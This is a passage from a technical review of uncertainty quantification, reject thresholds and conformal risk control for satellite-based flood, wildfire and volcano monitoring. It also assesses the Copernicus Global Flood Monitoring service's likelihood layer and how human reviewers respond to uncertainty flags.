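The lower end of the review zone is sensitive to small errors in the probability. If a network gives 0.01 to a group of villages of which 4% flood, not raising an alarm costs 0.80 per village, while a review would cost 0.50. An error of the same size hardly matters at the upper end. If the network gives 0.52 where the true frequency is 0.49, an alarm costs 0.51, while a review would cost 0.50. A low overall calibration error is therefore not very reassuring, because calibration matters most around 0.025.

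Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, explains that someone who acts on a calibrated forecast as if it were the true probability gets the best average result that the forecast alone allows. But a calibrated forecast may contain very little information. An example is the map that gave every pixel in the Taiwanese study area a 2.3% chance of landslide. With the costs above, that is just under the review zone, so the best response to the map would be to do nothing anywhere, at an expected cost of 0.46 per pixel.

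Probabilities can also be calibrated for the wrong mix of cases. The Mediterranean fire forecasts were tested on a far higher share of fires than really occurs, so they would need correcting before anyone applied the cost rule to them.

Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which Guan and colleagues call impossible to obtain in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and reviews when the probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports an advantage on images that combine several remote-sensing instruments. Separate thresholds can compensate for some miscalibration, for example if a network is overconfident about water but not about forest. They have to be tuned on labelled data, so they correct only the errors that appear there.

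### The same threshold in another model

*Uncertainty Aware Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Estimation from Satellite Data* (Lehmann, Gottschling and colleagues, 2024) sets a threshold in physical units. Its networks estimate a storm's maximum wind speed from three successive infrared images. It withholds every estimate with a predicted standard deviation above 9 knots, because an error of that size would on average move a storm into another hurricane category. All the methods it compares started from the same pretrained network and were tested on the same 43,000 images.

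| Method | Estimates kept | Error on all images | Error on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backpropagation | 100% | 9.27 knots | 9.27 knots |
| Gaussian output | 62% | 9.95 knots | 7.85 knots |
| Quantile regression | 44% | 10.95 knots | 7.67 knots |
| SWAG (sampling networks close to the trained one) | 11% | 9.78 knots | 4.36 knots |
| Quantile regression, adjusted on calibration data | 8% | 10.95 knots | 4.77 knots |
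| Deep ensemble | 0% | 16.19 knots | none kept |

Six of the twelve methods kept almost no predictions. The network with Bayes by Backpropagation had the lowest error, but it kept every prediction only because its standard deviations were far too small. The two quantile rows come from almost the same model. Widening its intervals to fit the calibration data cut the share kept from 44% to 8%, so even recalibrating a network changes the effect of its old threshold. Lehmann and colleagues note that a different threshold might suit several of the methods better. The threshold therefore has to be chosen again for each model.

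Reliability differs as much between classes as between models. In the cyclone data, most images show storms below hurricane strength, and both the errors and the quality of the uncertainty estimates were substantially worse for the strongest hurricanes. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (Kolluru, 2026) tested Prithvi-EO-2.0, a large network pretrained on satellite archives, on 19 floods absent from its training data. The overlap (IoU) between its flood maps and the reference maps was 52% on cropland and 4% under trees and in built-up areas. Some of the disagreement arose because the two sets of reference maps define a flood differently. Still, a threshold that gives a 5% error rate in fields can't be assumed to give the same rate in towns, and setting one for towns requires labelled examples of urban floods, which are scarce.

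### Conformal risk control

A threshold chosen from a held-out curve carries no guarantee on new data. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adds one. The method works with any trained network and makes no assumption about how its errors are distributed. The steps for a flood map are as follows.

1. Finish training and freeze the network. Set aside $n$ labelled images that played no part in training, the calibration set.

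2. Choose a loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the output becomes more cautious. Here the network marks a pixel as flooded if its flood probability is at least $t$, and the loss for image $i$ is the share of its flooded pixels that the map misses:

$$L_i(t)=\frac{\text{flooded pixels in image } i \text{ with probability below } t}{\text{all flooded pixels in image } i}$$

Lowering $t$ marks more pixels, so the loss can't rise.

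3. Choose a target $\alpha$, say 10%. Compute the average loss $\hat R_n(t)$ on the calibration images for a range of thresholds, and take the largest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n\,\hat R_n(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

4. Use that threshold on the next image. The expected share of flooded pixels missed is then at most $\alpha$.

The extra 1 in the numerator is the worst possible loss, assumed for the new image because its true loss is not yet known. With 20 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss on those images has to be 5.5% or less. If thresholds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 give average losses of 15%, 7% and 4%, the threshold to use is 0.1, although 0.3 also keeps the average loss below 10%. With 50 images the limit rises to 8.2%, and with fewer than nine images no threshold qualifies.

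To prove this, suppose we knew the new image's label and picked the largest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ images is at most $\alpha$. If the new image is the same kind of image as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most $\alpha$. In step 3, we assume the largest possible loss for the new image, so the threshold is the same or lower and the expected loss is still at most $\alpha$.

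Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on outlines of polyps in medical images, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so the method is not overcautious when there are plenty of labels. But the guarantee applies to the average over images, so a method that misses 60% of one flood and none of the next five still satisfies it.

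The condition on the loss rules out the obvious use for flags, which is to control the error rate among kept predictions. That rate can rise as more predictions are discarded, as it did for the hillsides, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such a loss the procedure can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) has since derived guarantees for losses of this kind. A simpler solution is to set the loss to 1 if a prediction is both wrong and unflagged, and 0 otherwise. The average of this loss is the "generalized risk" of Traub and colleagues, and flagging more predictions can never raise it. For the ten hillsides and a target of 20%, the rule allows one unflagged error, so the threshold flags the top two. With only ten labels, a target of 15% allows no unflagged errors, so the threshold has to flag five.

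Labels used for calibration can't also train the network, which is a problem when labels are scarce. In *Uncertainty-Aware Flood Segmentation from Sentinel 2 Observations with Conformal Prediction*, Konidakis, Panayidou and colleagues (2025) found a single held-out set limiting for that reason. They preferred a version that splits the data into several parts and uses each in turn for calibration.

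### A new flood breaks the assumption

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new image are equally likely to have come in any order. Images drawn at random from one archive meet this condition, but the first radar pass over a flood in a country outside the archive does not. Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, list a new sensor, a new season and a new region as common shifts in satellite images, and treat disaster scenes as closely related. A new flood can easily combine several of these shifts.

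Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for this case. The expected loss is at most $\alpha$ plus the sum, over all calibration images, of the distance between the distribution each image was drawn from and that of the new image. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With $\alpha=0.1$, 50 calibration images and a distance of only 0.02 for each, the bound is $0.1+50\times0.02=1.1$. This is uninformative because the loss, the fraction of the flood missed, cannot exceed 1.

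They also show that weighting the calibration images restores the guarantee if you know how much more common each kind of image is in the new place, and if the same image would have the same label in both places. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) likewise allows more relevant calibration data to be given more weight. For floods, the second condition is doubtful. Still water in a field looks dark to radar, but water among buildings may not, so the same brightness can have different labels in two places.

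In *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*, Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) used 403 expert-labelled radar image pairs from before and during floods. They tested on ten floods, holding out one at a time. For each test, they trained the network on the other floods and calibrated it on 66 to 78 images from those same floods, with a target of 10% missed water. They counted each image as one unit because errors within an image tend to occur together.

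The calibrated threshold missed 17.3% of the water in Somalia and 19.9% in Nigeria, although the Nigerian figure comes from only four images. In the other eight floods, the procedure met the target only because it chose a threshold of zero, which marks every pixel as flooded. The resulting maps showed between 4 and 22 times as much water as the labels. Compared with the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the IoU fell from 0.86 to 0.24 in the Mekong and from 0.55 to 0.05 in the United States.

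The new flood can't have caused those eight failures, because the threshold was fixed before the network saw any of it. The lowest threshold above zero that Nisfer and colleagues tried was 1/512, or about 0.2%, and even that failed on the calibration images. So the network must have given a probability below 0.2% to more than 8.6% of the water in each calibration image, on average. No threshold on the same probabilities can separate these confident misses from dry land. The average weights all images equally, so the cause could be a few images that contain only a small patch of water, all of which the network missed. With 70 calibration images, seven would be enough.

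A team might label some images of the new flood and recalibrate. Nisfer and colleagues tried this with random draws of 10, 20 and 50 local images, changing only the threshold. They counted a draw as a success if the threshold was above zero and the map met the target on the remaining images. With 10 labelled images, 0.95% of draws succeeded across seven floods, and with 20 images, 8% did across five. With 50, 24 of 30 draws succeeded in Paraguay and none did in India or the United States. Even in Paraguay, the typical map had an IoU of 0.27. These figures come from one dataset, with one training run per flood and with permanent rivers and lakes counted as water, so another network might do better. But few agencies could label 50 images in the first days of a flood, and in these tests 50 were usually not enough.

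### Declining to map the unfamiliar

If a guarantee holds only for familiar images, one option is to check first whether an image is familiar. Li, Matgen and Chini (2026) do this for radar flood maps in *Quantifying and Communicating Uncertainty in SAR-Based Flood Mapping via Density-Aware Neural Networks*, using the same framework as Nguyen and colleagues' river forecasts.

The network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its features. The method measures model uncertainty by estimating how densely the training examples fill the region of feature space around the input, and it doesn't map inputs where the density is low. For the remaining inputs, the entropy of the softmax output measures data uncertainty, and conformal risk control turns it into sets of labels. A clear pixel gets either "flooded" or "not flooded", and a doubtful one gets both. The density and the entropy come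 from a single run of the network, as in the earlier version that *Uncertainty Estimation in SAR-Based Flood Mapping Via Density-Aware Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Matgen and Chini, 2024) describes.

In the test on flooded towns, flooded vegetation and flooded bare soil, feature density separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with an average AUROC of 0.921. Bayesian neural networks scored 0.684 and deep ensembles 0.603, not far from the 0.5 of a random guess. One likely reason is that the networks in an ensemble are trained on the same images and can make the same prediction for an input unlike any of them, whereas feature density depends on the input rather than the predictions. This doesn't contradict the wildfire results, where model uncertainty helped a great deal, because the task there was to find wrong forecasts in familiar regions.

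When the method declined to map unfamiliar inputs, the average share of water it missed fell from 36.9% to 28.5%. A rescue team working from such a map would still overlook more than a quarter of the water. Someone else also has to map whatever the method declines.

With label sets, the share of pixels whose true label was missing from the output fell from 4.4% to 1.6%. These figures count all pixels, most of which are dry, so they can't be compared directly with the 28.5%. If 5% of an area is under water and a map misses 28.5% of that water, the missed water covers only 1.4% of the area. A user who sets a risk level of 5%, as Li and colleagues did, needs to know whether that means 5% of all pixels or 5% of the flooded ones. Nisfer and colleagues add that the study reports risks above the chosen level in complex cases where the new data don't match the old.

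Label sets suit a user who wants to limit the worst likely outcome rather than the average one. Simeone proves that such a user loses nothing by working from a well-chosen set of possible answers and picking the action whose worst case is best. With the earlier costs, the worst case for a village labelled "flooded or not" is 20 if the agency stays silent, 1 if it raises the alarm and 0.5 if it sends a reviewer, so it sends a reviewer. A village labelled only "not flooded" gets no alarm, and the procedure won't catch the mistake if that label is wrong.

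### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Most networks already in use have no built-in density estimate. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) introduces TARDIS, a detector that works with an already trained network and needs no labels from the new area. It clusters the network's internal activations for some training images and a batch of new ones, and treats clusters with hardly any training images as unfamiliar. A simple classifier then learns to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar clusters, and can rate further images almost instantly.

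Ekim and colleagues created 17 shifts by training on one region, disaster or set of land types and testing on another. TARDIS had an AUROC of 0.89 when the network moved from western to eastern Europe and 1.00 when it moved from a flood in Nepal to one in the American Midwest. Its lowest AUROC was 0.56, for highways, when the network had trained on nine other land types.

It is unclear how much TARDIS improves on the highest softmax probability. In the paper's comparison of methods, TARDIS averages 0.95 on the ten tests with a missing land type and 0.98 on the seven with a new place, time or disaster, against 0.90 and 0.92 for the softmax probability. But the paper's results for the individual tests average only about 0.88 and 0.95, which would put TARDIS slightly behind on missing land types and slightly ahead on the other seven tests.

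A bigger difficulty is deciding what to do when a detector flags an image as unfamiliar. A network trained on images of the Santa Rosa wildfire in California could distinguish them from images of the Woolsey fire, also in California, with an AUROC of 0.93. If two fires in one state look that different, a strict detector may flag every new disaster as unfamiliar, and an agency that followed it would never get a map when it needed one. Training on many fires might make the next one less likely to be flagged, but the test didn't cover that.

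Ekim and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,200 random patches from around the world, with a network that outlines farm fields. The detector mostly flagged deserts and polar regions, which are unlike the farmland in the training data. But the network can still be right in such places, for example when it finds no fields in the Sahara. The network performed poorly in some countries where the detector clearly classified few patches as either like or unlike the training data, such as Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam. At 0.003 seconds per patch, screening all of mainland Africa would take less than four hours on one graphics processor. Such a detector is therefore most useful for deciding where to collect new labels. It needs a fair number of images from the new area, and its clusters need regular updating.

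### Uncertainty trained once and reused

Even a perfect detector doesn't rank the predictions in a new place. One option is to train the uncertainty score on a large archive and then use it in the new place. Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues tested this with the small module mentioned earlier, which learns to rank images by a classifier's loss. They trained versions of it on BigEarthNet, on aerial photographs of France with 20 cm pixels, and on ImageNet's everyday photographs, then applied each version, unchanged, to images it had not been trained on.

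Uncertainty scores learned from Earth observation data carried over well to new datasets. The version trained on France did best on forests in Chile and New Zealand, and versions trained only on land still worked on a dataset of floating debris at sea. Merging BigEarthNet's 19 land types into five before training made little difference. The version trained on ImageNet usually did worse than random scores. Its image features were about as good as those of the others, so the failure came from the uncertainty module, which had learned what makes everyday photographs hard to classify.

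The module's main weakness was image resolution. Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues retrained it on BigEarthNet images coarsened from 10 m pixels to 20, 40 and 75 m. The original 10 m version was best for the sharp aerial datasets, and at 75 m the scores got worse almost everywhere. When they blurred the French photographs step by step, the advantage of training on sharper images shrank, disappeared at about 1.6 m per pixel, and reversed beyond that. A module trained on Sentinel-2 images may therefore be unreliable on drone photographs of a flood, even if its training data included many floods.

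In the discard tests on new tasks, removing the images with the highest scores generally lowered the loss of the network trained for the task. The exception was the French photographs, where the score tracked the loss of an image's worst pixel but not its average loss. Each of these networks had trained on labels from the new dataset, so it is unclear whether the score would still find the errors of a flood network used in a new country without training on labels from there.

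A score that is high for one module can be ordinary for another, because its size depends on the loss of the network behind each module. A team could still use the scores immediately in a new region to choose its 50 tiles for review, since that takes only a ranking. To apply a cost rule, it would first have to turn the scores into local flood probabilities, and for a conformal guarantee it would need a local calibration set. Both require labelled images from the region.

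## Human review and trust in environmental and disaster monitoring

The cost rule in the previous section assumed a reviewer who is always available and always right. Few agencies have one, and the largest radar flood-mapping service sends its maps to users without human review. It publishes several kinds of warning with each map, and users decide what to check.

### Flood maps without a person in the loop

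The Global Flood Monitoring (GFM) service is part of Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. Since 2021 it has automatically mapped floods from every image that the Sentinel-1 radar satellites take of ice-free land. In Copernicus's older Rapid Mapping service, experts collect and interpret images after an authorised user asks for help. This can delay maps enough to make them less useful to rescuers, as Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues (2026) explain in *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring service*. GFM must deliver its maps within eight hours of image acquisition and typically takes less than five.

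Three algorithms map flooding in each image. The German Aerospace Centre (DLR) algorithm looks for dark areas in the new image alone. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) algorithm compares the new image with the previous one from the same orbit. The Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) algorithm compares each pixel with the brightness expected for that day of the year, based on years of earlier images. A 20 m pixel counts as flooded if at least two of the three algorithms classify it as flooded.

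The three rely on thresholds, fuzzy logic and Bayesian inference rather than deep networks, so the service's uncertainty figures are not learned variances, and the results in the earlier sections don't apply to them. But the people who use the maps face the same problem as anyone who receives a flagged prediction.

Users get three kinds of warning. The likelihood layer gives each pixel a likelihood from 0 to 100. The exclusion mask marks ground where this radar cannot detect a flood, such as dense forest, cities and dry sand. It also marks high ground where floods are unlikely, and in total it covers 69.9% of the world's land outside Antarctica. The advisory flags mark regions where frost, wet snow, dry soil or wind may have distorted the image. These flags are coarse because the service detects unusually dark ground at a scale of 20 km and adds a 14 km margin around it.

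Unlike the advisory flags, the exclusion mask changes the flood map. The service changes any pixel inside the mask that the algorithms classify as flooded to "no flood", according to the Expert Flood Monitoring Alliance's *Global Flood Monitoring (GFM) Product User Manual* (2025). Someone who opens only the flood layer therefore can't tell excluded ground from dry ground.

Wagner and colleagues describe the exclusion of urban floods as a safeguard against unreliable maps, which is reasonable for the flood map itself. But the service also estimates how many people a flood affects by laying the flood map over a population map. That estimate leaves out people in flooded city streets, so it can be far too low where the most people live.

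### How the service computes a likelihood

The Global Flood Monitoring service uses three algorithms, each with its own measure of confidence, and converts these measures to a common scale on which 50 separates "flooded" from "not flooded". Krullikowski, Chow and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *Estimating ensemble likelihoods for the Sentinel-1 based Global Flood Monitoring product*.

The DLR algorithm gives a fuzzy value $F$ from 0 to 100. It is the average of three scores, which are higher for darker pixels, flatter ground and larger patches of water. Its dividing line is at 60, so the service rescales it:

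$$L_{\text{DLR}}=\begin{cases}100-1.25\,(100-F) & \text{if } F\ge 60\\ F/1.2 & \text{if } F<60\end{cases}$$

The LIST algorithm estimates the probability that a pixel is water and the probability that it has changed since the previous image, and uses the smaller of the two. The TU Wien algorithm uses Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability of flooding, and reports the probability that its own classification is wrong. The service converts this back into a likelihood of flooding. If the probability of error is above 0.2, the algorithm returns no result for that pixel.

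A pixel's likelihood is the mean of the available values. For example, if $F$ is 70, which becomes 62.5, and the LIST and TU Wien probabilities are 55% and 85%, the likelihood is 67.5.

Krullikowski and colleagues acknowledge that this average mixes probabilities with fuzzy values. A probability of 80% means an 80% chance that the pixel is water, whereas a fuzzy value of 80 means that the pixel fits the description of water to a degree of 80%. They chose a simple mean because crisis managers need a figure they can read quickly, and they call the result a heuristic.

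The mean also hides disagreement between the three algorithms. Likelihoods of 95, 90 and 10 average 65, and so do 55, 60 and 80. In the first case, two algorithms give a flood a very high likelihood and the third gives it a very low one, so someone should find out why. In the second, all three give a likelihood above 50, though two are only slightly above it. A user who sees only the 65 can't tell these cases apart, but could if shown the three separate values.

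The mean also does not always match the vote. With values of 55, 55 and 5, two of the three algorithms classify the pixel as flooded, but the mean is 38. Krullikowski and colleagues note that flooded pixels can have likelihoods below 50, whereas according to the user manual they lie between 50 and 100.

Descriptions of the service also differ on what happens when one algorithm returns nothing and the other two disagree. Wagner and colleagues write that the more confident algorithm decides, and that a tie counts as flooded. The manual requires both remaining algorithms to agree before a pixel counts as flooded. Such cases tend to occur where the evidence is weak, because TU Wien's algorithm returns nothing there. The first rule is more likely to raise a false alarm and the second to miss a flood, so a rescue team needs to know which one produced its map.

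### What the quality checks found

Krullikowski and colleagues tested the likelihoods on two scenes. One was a flood in Myanmar in July 2019, with an optical satellite map from the day before as the reference. More than 80% of the pixels had likelihoods in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. The rest were flooded more often than their likelihoods implied, mostly along the edges of flooded patches and along rivers. In this scene, a pixel mapped as dry with a likelihood of 40 was therefore a better candidate for checking than its likelihood alone would indicate.

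The other scene was a dry part of Somalia with no flood. The algorithms often disagreed along dried-out river channels, which appear dark in radar images, and the cautious rule for disagreements removed these false floods. This is useful evidence about false alarms, but the scene had no flood, so it can't be used to test whether the likelihoods help people find missed water.

Missed water turned out to be the bigger problem. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published a quality report for 2023 that compares the flood maps of twelve events with reference maps made from radar and optical images. The main measure is the same overlap (IoU) used for segmentation earlier, and the target is 70%. Five of the twelve show the range:

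| Flood | Pixels correct | Overlap | Mapped flood that was wrong | Real flood that the map missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, September 2023 | 97.3% | 82.1% | 4.8% | 14.3% |
| Italy, May 2023 | 99.7% | 82.0% | 2.0% | 16.6% |
| Texas, August 2017 | 99.1% | 61.6% | 2.5% | 37.4% |
| Morocco, January 2021 | 99.9% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 81.4% |
| Myanmar, July 2021 | 95.0% | 11.0% | 7.7% | 88.9% |

Seven of the twelve events reached 70%, and the report also counts an eighth, which reached 69.9%. In every event, the share of the real flood that the map missed was larger than the share of the mapped area that was wrongly mapped as flooded.

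The majority vote caused some of the missed water. In Morocco one algorithm found almost no water, so a pixel appeared as flooded only if both of the others agreed. In Myanmar all three found too little, some much less than others, and the vote discarded water that the better ones had found. These lone detections may still appear in the likelihood layer as values somewhat below 50. Wagner and colleagues observe that the likelihoods often trace a river where the flood map is patchy, and they suggest that users can set their own threshold on the layer to suit local conditions. The 2023 report tests only the flood layer, so it doesn't show how much of the missing water a lower threshold would recover.

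Twelve events are a small sample. Trained interpreters also judged about 55,000 points around the world for an archive made with an earlier version of the service, without knowing how the service had classified each point. The overlap for floods was 43.7%. In a separate check of 104 floods from 2022 to 2024, the service detected 73. Its maps showed no flood in 21 cases, and the satellite had taken no image in the other 10. Every undetected flood was small or medium, and only one Sentinel-1 satellite was working at the time.

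### Where to send boats and where to send questions

EODC, the Vienna data centre that leads the consortium behind the service, advises users to base urgent decisions on flood maps with high certainty. Krullikowski and colleagues add that users should consider checking other data before they commit resources to flooded areas where the algorithms disagreed. Both recommendations concern pixels mapped as flooded. In the 2021 Myanmar event, for every 100 km² of real flood, the map showed about 12 km², of which less than 1 km² was wrong. Checking everything on that map would have removed the false flood but left 89 km² of real flood undetected.

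The wildfire study's reading of its Madrid map, that low predicted danger with high uncertainty calls for caution, puts the emphasis on the areas that the prediction plays down. The same reasoning applies to floods. Suppose a map covers 1,000 villages:

| Villages | On the map | Share really flooded | Flooded villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Flooded, high confidence | 90% | 36 |
| 100 | Dry, low confidence | 20% | 20 |
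| 860 | Dry, high confidence | 1% | about 9 |

Boats sent to the 40 villages confidently mapped as flooded reach 36 that are flooded, but about 29 flooded villages remain, 20 of them in the uncertain group. Phoning villages in that group would find one flooded village in every five calls, compared with about one in a hundred among villages confidently mapped as dry. An agency that deals with the certain areas before checking the uncertain ones may leave people in the uncertain areas without help for days.

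The two kinds of advice are therefore compatible if the uncertainty flag and the prediction lead to different actions. Responders can send help where the map shows flooding with high confidence, and investigate where it shows dry ground with low confidence by calling, flying a drone or getting another satellite image. If nobody in a village answers the phone, that village becomes a higher priority. Excluded areas need the same checks, because the map contains no information about them.

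The service misses more water than it falsely detects, and its map already draws attention to pixels just above 50. A team looking for missed floods would therefore do better to check likelihoods of, say, 20 to 50 than a range centred on 50, and to adjust that range using past floods in its own area.

### Checking a tenth of the images

The volcano test set in the four-task study has 7,537 images, so checking the most uncertain 10% means looking at 754. At five minutes each, that would take about 63 hours. Spread evenly over the roughly seven years the dataset covers, that is about two images a week, which an observatory could manage.

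The purpose would be to catch missed eruptions, although the images show ground movement, which may or may not precede an eruption. The earlier estimate of 264 missed deformations assumed equal precision and recall. As a baseline, a random tenth of the images would contain about 26 of them.

Flagging improves on this if two things hold together. The most uncertain tenth must contain more than its share of the misses, and reviewers must recognise them when they see them. If $s$ is the share of all misses that fall in the flagged tenth, and $r_f$ and $r_r$ are the shares of missed deformations that reviewers recognise among flagged and random images, flagging catches more when

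$$s\,r_f>0.1\,r_r$$

Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the misses in a random sample, but only 60% of those in flagged images, which are harder to recognise. If the flagged tenth of images contains 40% of all misses, reviewers catch 63 misses, compared with 24 when checking at random. If it contains only 15% and reviewers recognise half of them, they catch 20, fewer than with random checking.

Kondylatos and colleagues found that missed deformation tends to have higher uncertainty than detected deformation, which suggests that $s$ is above 0.1. They don't report $s$, and the rise in their discard curve shows that some bad errors are on images with lower uncertainty.

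Many of the flagged images may also be ones that the network has already classified as "deformation", which an observatory would look at anyway. If 300 of the 754 are like this, only 454 checks can find a missed deformation. It makes more sense to have people review every "deformation" image, rank the "no deformation" images separately, and use the 754 checks on the most uncertain of those.

Flood maps are much harder to review because they cover so much ground. A Sentinel-1 scene measures roughly 250 by 170 km, or about 26,000 tiles of 1.28 km. If the exclusion mask removes 70% of them, reviewing a tenth of the rest means checking 780 tiles. At a minute each, that would take one person 13 hours, longer than the eight hours allowed for delivering the map. In their preprint, Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues (2025) report that the service processes hundreds of image acquisitions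 a day. Reviewing all of them this way is not feasible, so any review has to start with places where a flood is likely and people live.

### What reviewers do with a flag

The formula above treats $r_f$ as a fixed property of the reviewers, but $r_f$ also depends on what they are shown. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using wildlife photographs and a system that deferred some decisions to people. They varied whether people were told that the system had deferred to them and whether they saw its prediction. People were significantly more accurate when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction.

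One plausible explanation is that seeing the network's answer sways people, even when the system has flagged it as unreliable. A flood or volcano team might therefore show the reviewer the image and the flag, and record the reviewer's judgement before revealing the network's answer. The interpreters who checked the GFM archive worked in much this way, but ordinary users of the service usually start from the finished flood map.

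Even when people use uncertainty sensibly, their decisions may not improve. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not by itself make the decisions they reached with the model more accurate. They point out that any gain in accuracy also depends on whether people have knowledge that the model lacks.

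The benefit of human review depends on how accurate reviewers are on the images a network flags as uncertain. Suppose a network flags 100 images and is right on 60 of them. Reviewers who are right 85% of the time on ordinary images would add 25 correct answers if they did as well on the flagged ones. But the flagged images are the ambiguous ones, and if reviewers are right on only 65 of them, review adds five correct answers.

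Images without flags can also cause trouble through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, in place of one's own checking. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated this bias in a simulated flying task. People with a mostly reliable automated aid were more likely to miss events that the aid failed to report than people who had no aid and watched the instruments themselves. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when other instruments contradicted it.

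Flagging uncertain tiles for review could do little for a map's accuracy, or even reduce it, if analysts stop checking the unflagged tiles. Suppose a map has 60 wrong tiles, and analysts who skim the whole map catch 30 of them. With flags, they check only the flagged tiles and catch 80% of the errors there. If 40 of the errors are in flagged tiles, they catch 32, which is hardly better. If only 30 are, they catch 24, and the map ends up with more errors than it would have without flags.

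Checking a random sample of unflagged tiles helps catch errors that the uncertainty estimates missed. If 20 of 900 unflagged tiles contain errors, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The team can also use the sample to keep estimating how often "certain" predictions are wrong in the current event, which cannot be determined from past events' discard curves.

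False alarms can also cause frustration and mistrust, as the Expert Flood Monitoring Alliance warns in its manual. They are hard to avoid in a service that monitors everywhere, because most scenes contain no flood. If 10 of 300 scenes contain a flood and the service falsely detects one in 5% of the others, users get about 14 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. The service's developers worried about this from the start and added filters that removed small isolated patches. According to the preprint, the filters also removed small and scattered floods.

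### When a second look at the same image isn't enough

A reviewer can correct an error if the image contains the answer but the network failed to learn it. An experienced reviewer may well help with this kind of uncertainty, called model uncertainty. For example, an InSAR analyst who has seen hundreds of badly processed images will recognise one even if the network was never trained on any.

Having people review the image does little to resolve data uncertainty. If wind has roughened the water so that it reflects radar like a field, or if water vapour has produced rings that look exactly like those of a swelling volcano, the reviewer has the same problem as the network. Asking more people to look mainly shows how much they disagree, so reviewers need information that was not in the image.

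Reviewers could check an uncertain prediction of volcanic swelling against GPS readings or another InSAR pair from different dates. Swelling usually continues from one satellite pass to the next while the weather changes, so a pattern that appears in several independent pairs is more likely to be real.

The interpreters who checked the GFM flood archive had radar and optical images from before and after each event, plus very detailed aerial and satellite pictures. Someone reviewing a new flood map within hours has less evidence to work with. The service publishes the satellite's planned passes for the next three days, so a user can see whether a better image is coming. With two satellites, the average wait between images is one to three days in Europe and six to twelve days over most of the rest of the world outside the priority regions. That is often too long where people may be trapped,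 so a drone or a phone call is better.

The advisory flags could help in choosing between these options because they indicate why a prediction is doubtful. Wind on a lake may drop within hours, so a new radar image could resolve the doubt. Frozen ground can stay dark to radar for weeks, so an optical image or a local report is more useful. However, Wagner and colleagues note in the preprint that the flags work well for snow and frost over large areas but poorly in deserts, and that they usually fail to appear for false floods on farmland because the affected patches are too small.

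One stated purpose of Copernicus's automatic GFM service is to help authorities decide which area to request from Rapid Mapping, where experts can use more detailed images from other satellites. A likelihood map could guide that choice. An authority could request an inhabited stretch of river where the likelihoods are just below 50 or the exclusion mask covers a town, rather than the largest mapped flood, which the automatic service has probably captured well.

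### Explaining a likelihood to people with other things to do

Krullikowski and colleagues chose the word "likelihood" over "uncertainty" because most users already have some idea of what likelihood means, while uncertainty is a negative term that they may find harder to understand. They also combined three layers into one so that users wouldn't have to compare them. Both choices make sense for someone reading a map in the middle of the night, but the single scale is still easy to misread.

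The manual's summary table describes the layer as the likelihood of "correct flood classification" from 0 to 100%, which implies that a pixel with a value of 5 is almost certainly misclassified. Elsewhere the manual explains that 5 means high confidence that the pixel is not flooded, and that the least certain pixels are those near 50. A user who relied on the table alone would send reviewers to the pixels most confidently classified as dry. Labels such as "probably dry", "unclear" and "probably flooded" would avoid this mistake, with the number still available to users who want it.

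The number is also an average of unlike quantities, so it is not a percentage in the usual sense. Krullikowski and colleagues checked it against real outcomes in only one scene, in Myanmar. A flood manager elsewhere who reads 40 as a 40% chance of flooding and enters it in a cost rule is therefore using a figure that nobody has calibrated for that region. Records of past floods could support a better estimate, for example that about 55 of 100 similar pixels in this river basin turned out to be under water.

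There is evidence that people without special training can use probabilities. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, had participants decide whether to treat roads against ice. Participants given the probability of freezing made better decisions than those given only a temperature forecast, and forecast errors harmed their decisions less. However, weather forecasts are familiar, and the probabilities in the study were calibrated. A flood likelihood would also have to be calibrated before one could expect the same benefit.

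### Measuring whether the warnings help

The Joint Research Centre's report for 2023 tracks seven indicators for the GFM service, which are availability, delivery time, accuracy, unique visitors, total visitors, downloads and website response, measured by automated tests that simulate a person clicking through the site. Availability was 99.8% that year, according to Wagner and colleagues. They reasonably take the rapid growth in use as a sign that the service meets a need, but download counts don't show whether anyone opened the likelihood layer or changed a decision because of it.

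An agency could use records it mostly keeps already to measure how much the warning helps. For each event, it would record which zones its analysts checked and why, what they found, how long it took and whether the response changed. If the analysts chose some zones by likelihood and an equal number at random, the gain from the warning would be the difference between the two groups in floods found per hour of work. The agency would need to record zones on the exclusion mask separately, because no likelihood could have flagged a flood there.
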